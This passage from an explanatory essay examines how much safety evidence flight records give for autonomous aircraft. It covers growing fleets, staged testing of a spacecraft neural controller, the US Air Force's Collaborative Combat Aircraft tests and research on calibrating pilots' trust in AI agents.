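A growing fleet has a shorter horizon. With the same 90% prior and 5% limit, a fleet of fixed size that has flown safely for one year can fly for three more. If the fleet instead grows at a constant rate from zero, it can fly for only one more year, because more aircraft share the permitted flights. In one of the paper's examples, which uses a 92% prior, an operator runs five vehicles safely for two years and then adds ten a month, and the horizon falls to 10 months. If the operator adds only three a month for the first year, the horizon never falls below about 15 months.

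These figures assume that the software and its use stay the same. If engineers retrain the controller between stages, they have to show that the new version is no worse before they can count the earlier flights as evidence. Staging also raises an ethical problem when the aircraft flies over people who haven't agreed to take part, because they bear the risk from the remaining 10% doubt while the developer collects evidence. It is fairer to move to the next stage only when the whole safety case supports it, including the response to every near miss, than to move after a set number of uneventful flights.

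Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, accept some uncertainty at release if the expected level of safety is acceptable and feedback from service quickly reduces the uncertainty. The second condition is hard to meet for aircraft because a company has to detect problems, understand them and restrict the fleet before the same fault causes another accident.

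### An example from orbit

*A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, October 2026) shows what the early stages can look like. It describes a "trust gap" in which operators won't trust a system that has had little testing and won't allow much testing of a system they don't trust. The framework addresses this by adding real-world elements to the tests one at a time.

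One team tested a neural network in stages. The network chose where a small satellite should point, and had to keep a sensor within 30 degrees of its target and at least 45 degrees away from the Sun. The team ran it thousands of times in a simple simulation, then ten times on the flight processor with a simulated satellite, then eight times with the satellite's attitude control hardware connected. Finally, they tested it in orbit.

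The ten processor tests showed that the network sent commands too often for the satellite to settle between manoeuvres, and that its pointing commands were calculated incorrectly. Ten tests are too few to establish a low failure rate, but these found faults while they were still easy to fix.

In orbit, the satellite turned away from its target when the Sun came too close, as intended. Its orientation was usually within 5 degrees of the simulated one. The team made this comparison after the flight, using the satellite's actual starting conditions, so the match shows that the simulator was accurate but doesn't count as a forecast. A separate monitor that predicts the network's performance began to show a decline about 350 seconds before the satellite missed its pointing requirement. That much warning is useful for a satellite, but a dogfighting jet may need a warning within a fraction of a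 second.

### Four decisions

Evidence that is ample for one use can be almost worthless for another. In the table below, the passenger limit comes from a regulator. The other rates are illustrative, including the fighter rate, which is the round figure used earlier.

| Decision | Failure that matters | Rate wanted | Evidence that carries most weight | Role of flight counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
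| Another test with a safety pilot | Loss of the jet or a collision, despite the pilot | About 2 per 100,000 hours, as for crewed fighters | Tests of the safety trips, the pilot's switch and the separation rules | Show that the easier steps went well |
| An uncrewed flight over a closed range | The jet leaving the range | Below 1 in 10,000 flights | Provoked tests of the boundary monitor, plus a separate way to end the flight | Limit how often the jet is likely to crash inside the range |
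| Military service | Loss of the aircraft or a collision with a crewed one | Losses no more frequent than for crewed fighters, and collisions much rarer | Tests of the protections in service conditions, then a staged fleet record | Become strong evidence after about 150,000 hours on one version |
| Carrying passengers | Any catastrophic failure condition | 1 in a billion per hour for each condition | A design in which the network can't cause a catastrophe, with a certified monitor and backup | Support predictions for a limited period |

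**Another test with a safety pilot.** The pilot is aboard to take over when needed, so a takeover isn't the failure that matters here. After 21 flights without a takeover, the takeover rate could still be as high as 13% per flight, but that isn't a reason to refuse a 22nd. At that rate, with 90-minute flights, the pilot and the safety trips could fail in no more than about 1 in 4,400 takeovers if the aircraft were to match the fighter loss rate. The team should therefore spend most of its effort on those protections.

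On an uncrewed flight over a closed range, no pilot can take over if the software fails, but the person most likely to die in a crash is no longer aboard. The team can therefore tolerate more crashes, as long as they happen inside the range boundary. If it accepts losing the jet on 1 flight in 100, 299 flights without a loss would be enough to show that rate, which is feasible for a well-funded programme. The same flights couldn't show that the jet leaves the range less than once in 10,000 flights, so the boundary monitor needs its own tests.

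Aircraft in military service will meet weather, opponents and friendly aircraft that the test range never included. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) calculates how much a self-driving vehicle's old safety record helps when the vehicle moves to a new setting. In its example, 200 safe scenarios in the new setting give 84% confidence in the vehicle's safety, and adding 1,000 safe scenarios from the old setting raises this to about 90%. But the new setting is easier, with adverse conditions in 9% of scenarios instead of 14%, which helps to justify a 90% belief that the vehicle will do no worse there. An air force moving from a test range to a war would find it very hard to justify the same belief.

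Strigini and Povyakalo explain why 90% confidence that the software has no catastrophic fault isn't enough to justify carrying passengers, even if it seems to satisfy the rule that a catastrophic failure is "not anticipated" during the life of the aircraft type. If the software does have a fault, it might cause a crash on 1 flight in 100. With a 10% chance of a fault, the expected risk on the first flight would then be 1 in 1,000.

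Rushby and colleagues argue that regulators already handle this problem in stages, though without doing the calculation. An aircraft type may make about 1,000 test flights before approval and tens of millions of flights in service. The tests can't support a prediction for the type's whole life, but they can help support one for the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. Experience from those months then supports a prediction for the next six, when the fleet is larger.

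This works only if the prior is very strong. Suppose 1,000 safe test flights are followed by 5,000 flights in service. With 90% prior confidence, the chance of no catastrophe during those 5,000 flights is at least 94%, a guarantee no airline would accept. With 99% prior confidence, it is at least 99.4%, but nobody has shown how to justify 99% confidence in a learned controller that has no independent backup.

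### The Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The US Air Force is now making the military decision on wider use for its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. It bought two designs, the YFQ-42A from General Atomics and the YFQ-44A from Anduril. After the YFQ-42A crash, Col. Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the Air Force's fighter programmes, said the response "validates our approach to accept acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk", according to Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight*. He added that this approach lets the programme reach service sooner.

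There is a good case for accepting the loss of some test aircraft. The crash hurt nobody and revealed an autopilot fault that could have done far more harm in formation with crewed jets. Because the Air Force had two suppliers, a planned exercise with the YFQ-44A went ahead in the same week. A programme that refused to lose any test aircraft would probably fly more cautiously and leave more faults for its squadrons to discover.

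But test risk replaces operational risk only if the tests find the faults before the aircraft enter service, and the schedule makes that harder. *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen* (Novelly, 2026) reports that the Air Force awarded production contracts for both designs in mid-June, about ten weeks after the crash, while six other companies were still competing to develop the autonomy software. Flights made before the Air Force selects the mission software can support the case for the airframe and flight autonomy, but they can't establish that software's reliability.

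Helfrich's word "validates" is also too strong. The quick repair is evidence that the team can respond to a fault, not that the policy reduces risk in service. That would require a loss rate from service, which doesn't exist yet.

The tests in autumn 2026 moved closer to how squadrons would use the aircraft:

- In September, the YFQ-42A was flying with crewed Air Force fighters, as Trevithick (2026) reported in *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters*. Aviation Week's *U.S. Air Force Prepares To Put Its CCAs To The Test* described preparations to test the aircraft in an exercise called Emerald Flag.
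- In October, the Air Force reported that an F-22 had directed a YFQ-44A in flight, according to Singsit (2026), in *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*.
- In November, a YFQ-42A fired an air-to-air missile from its internal weapons bay over the China Lake range, according to D'Urso (2026), in *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay*.

The missile test is a good example of staging. The aircraft first carried inert weapons so that engineers could check its handling, its data link with the weapon and its response to an operator's commands (Rogoway, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile And Did It From Its Weapons Bay*). It then fired a live missile at a purely digital target in secluded airspace (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*). The shot showed that the aircraft could release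 the weapon, but it is very weak evidence about how often the mission autonomy would make a dangerous choice.

DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026) says the shot leads into a validation event in December. Rogoway reports that the Air Force wants at least 500 of these first CCAs by 2032. For a fleet growing that quickly, the most useful results to publish would be the number of flights on each software version, the interventions by monitors and operators, and the conditions in which those interventions happened.

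### What pilots feel and what the evidence justifies

Pilots who fly with these aircraft also have to decide how closely to watch them. DARPA's *Air Combat Evolution* lists measuring, calibrating, increasing and predicting human trust among the aims of the ACE programme. Calibrating trust means matching it to what the autonomy can do. Increasing trust helps only when pilots trust the system less than the evidence justifies.

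Researchers at the University of Iowa studied pilots' trust in AI agents in L-29 jet trainers, using cockpit sensors to record the pilots' physical responses. The pilots handled wider battle tasks while an AI agent was meant to do the dogfighting. In January 2023, the Test Pilot School used a simulator event to examine how well pilots and agents worked together, and DARPA planned further flights in the X-62A to study trust.

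SoarTech, which led the first phase of the trust research, combined pilots' behaviour with the sensor data to model their trust. According to Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human – AI Trust*, the next step was to compare that trust with the abilities of the dogfighting algorithms. Without this comparison, researchers couldn't tell whether a high trust score came from a pilot who understood an excellent agent or from one who hadn't noticed a poor agent's mistakes.

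Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, tested a system that helps pilots divide their attention between the autonomy and their other tasks. They measured pilots' gaze, workload, performance and trust during live combat manoeuvres. With the system on, performance and trust rose and mental workload fell.

The agents' control of the aircraft was only simulated in this experiment, so a safety case can't use the pilots' increased trust as evidence of how safely the agents fly. The attention system may well have made the pilots better supervisors, which would be valuable.

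A pilot's trust in the agent can still affect safety when the pilot is one of the safeguards. In the X-62A's closest passes, the gap to the other jet shrank by 1,760 feet a second. If the pilot trusted the agent enough to look away for two seconds, the jets would get 3,520 feet closer in that time, which is more than the smallest separation officials reported. If a safety case assumes the pilot will intervene in time, the team should measure how quickly pilots notice errors introduced on purpose after many uneventful flights, when they are most likely to have stopped watching.
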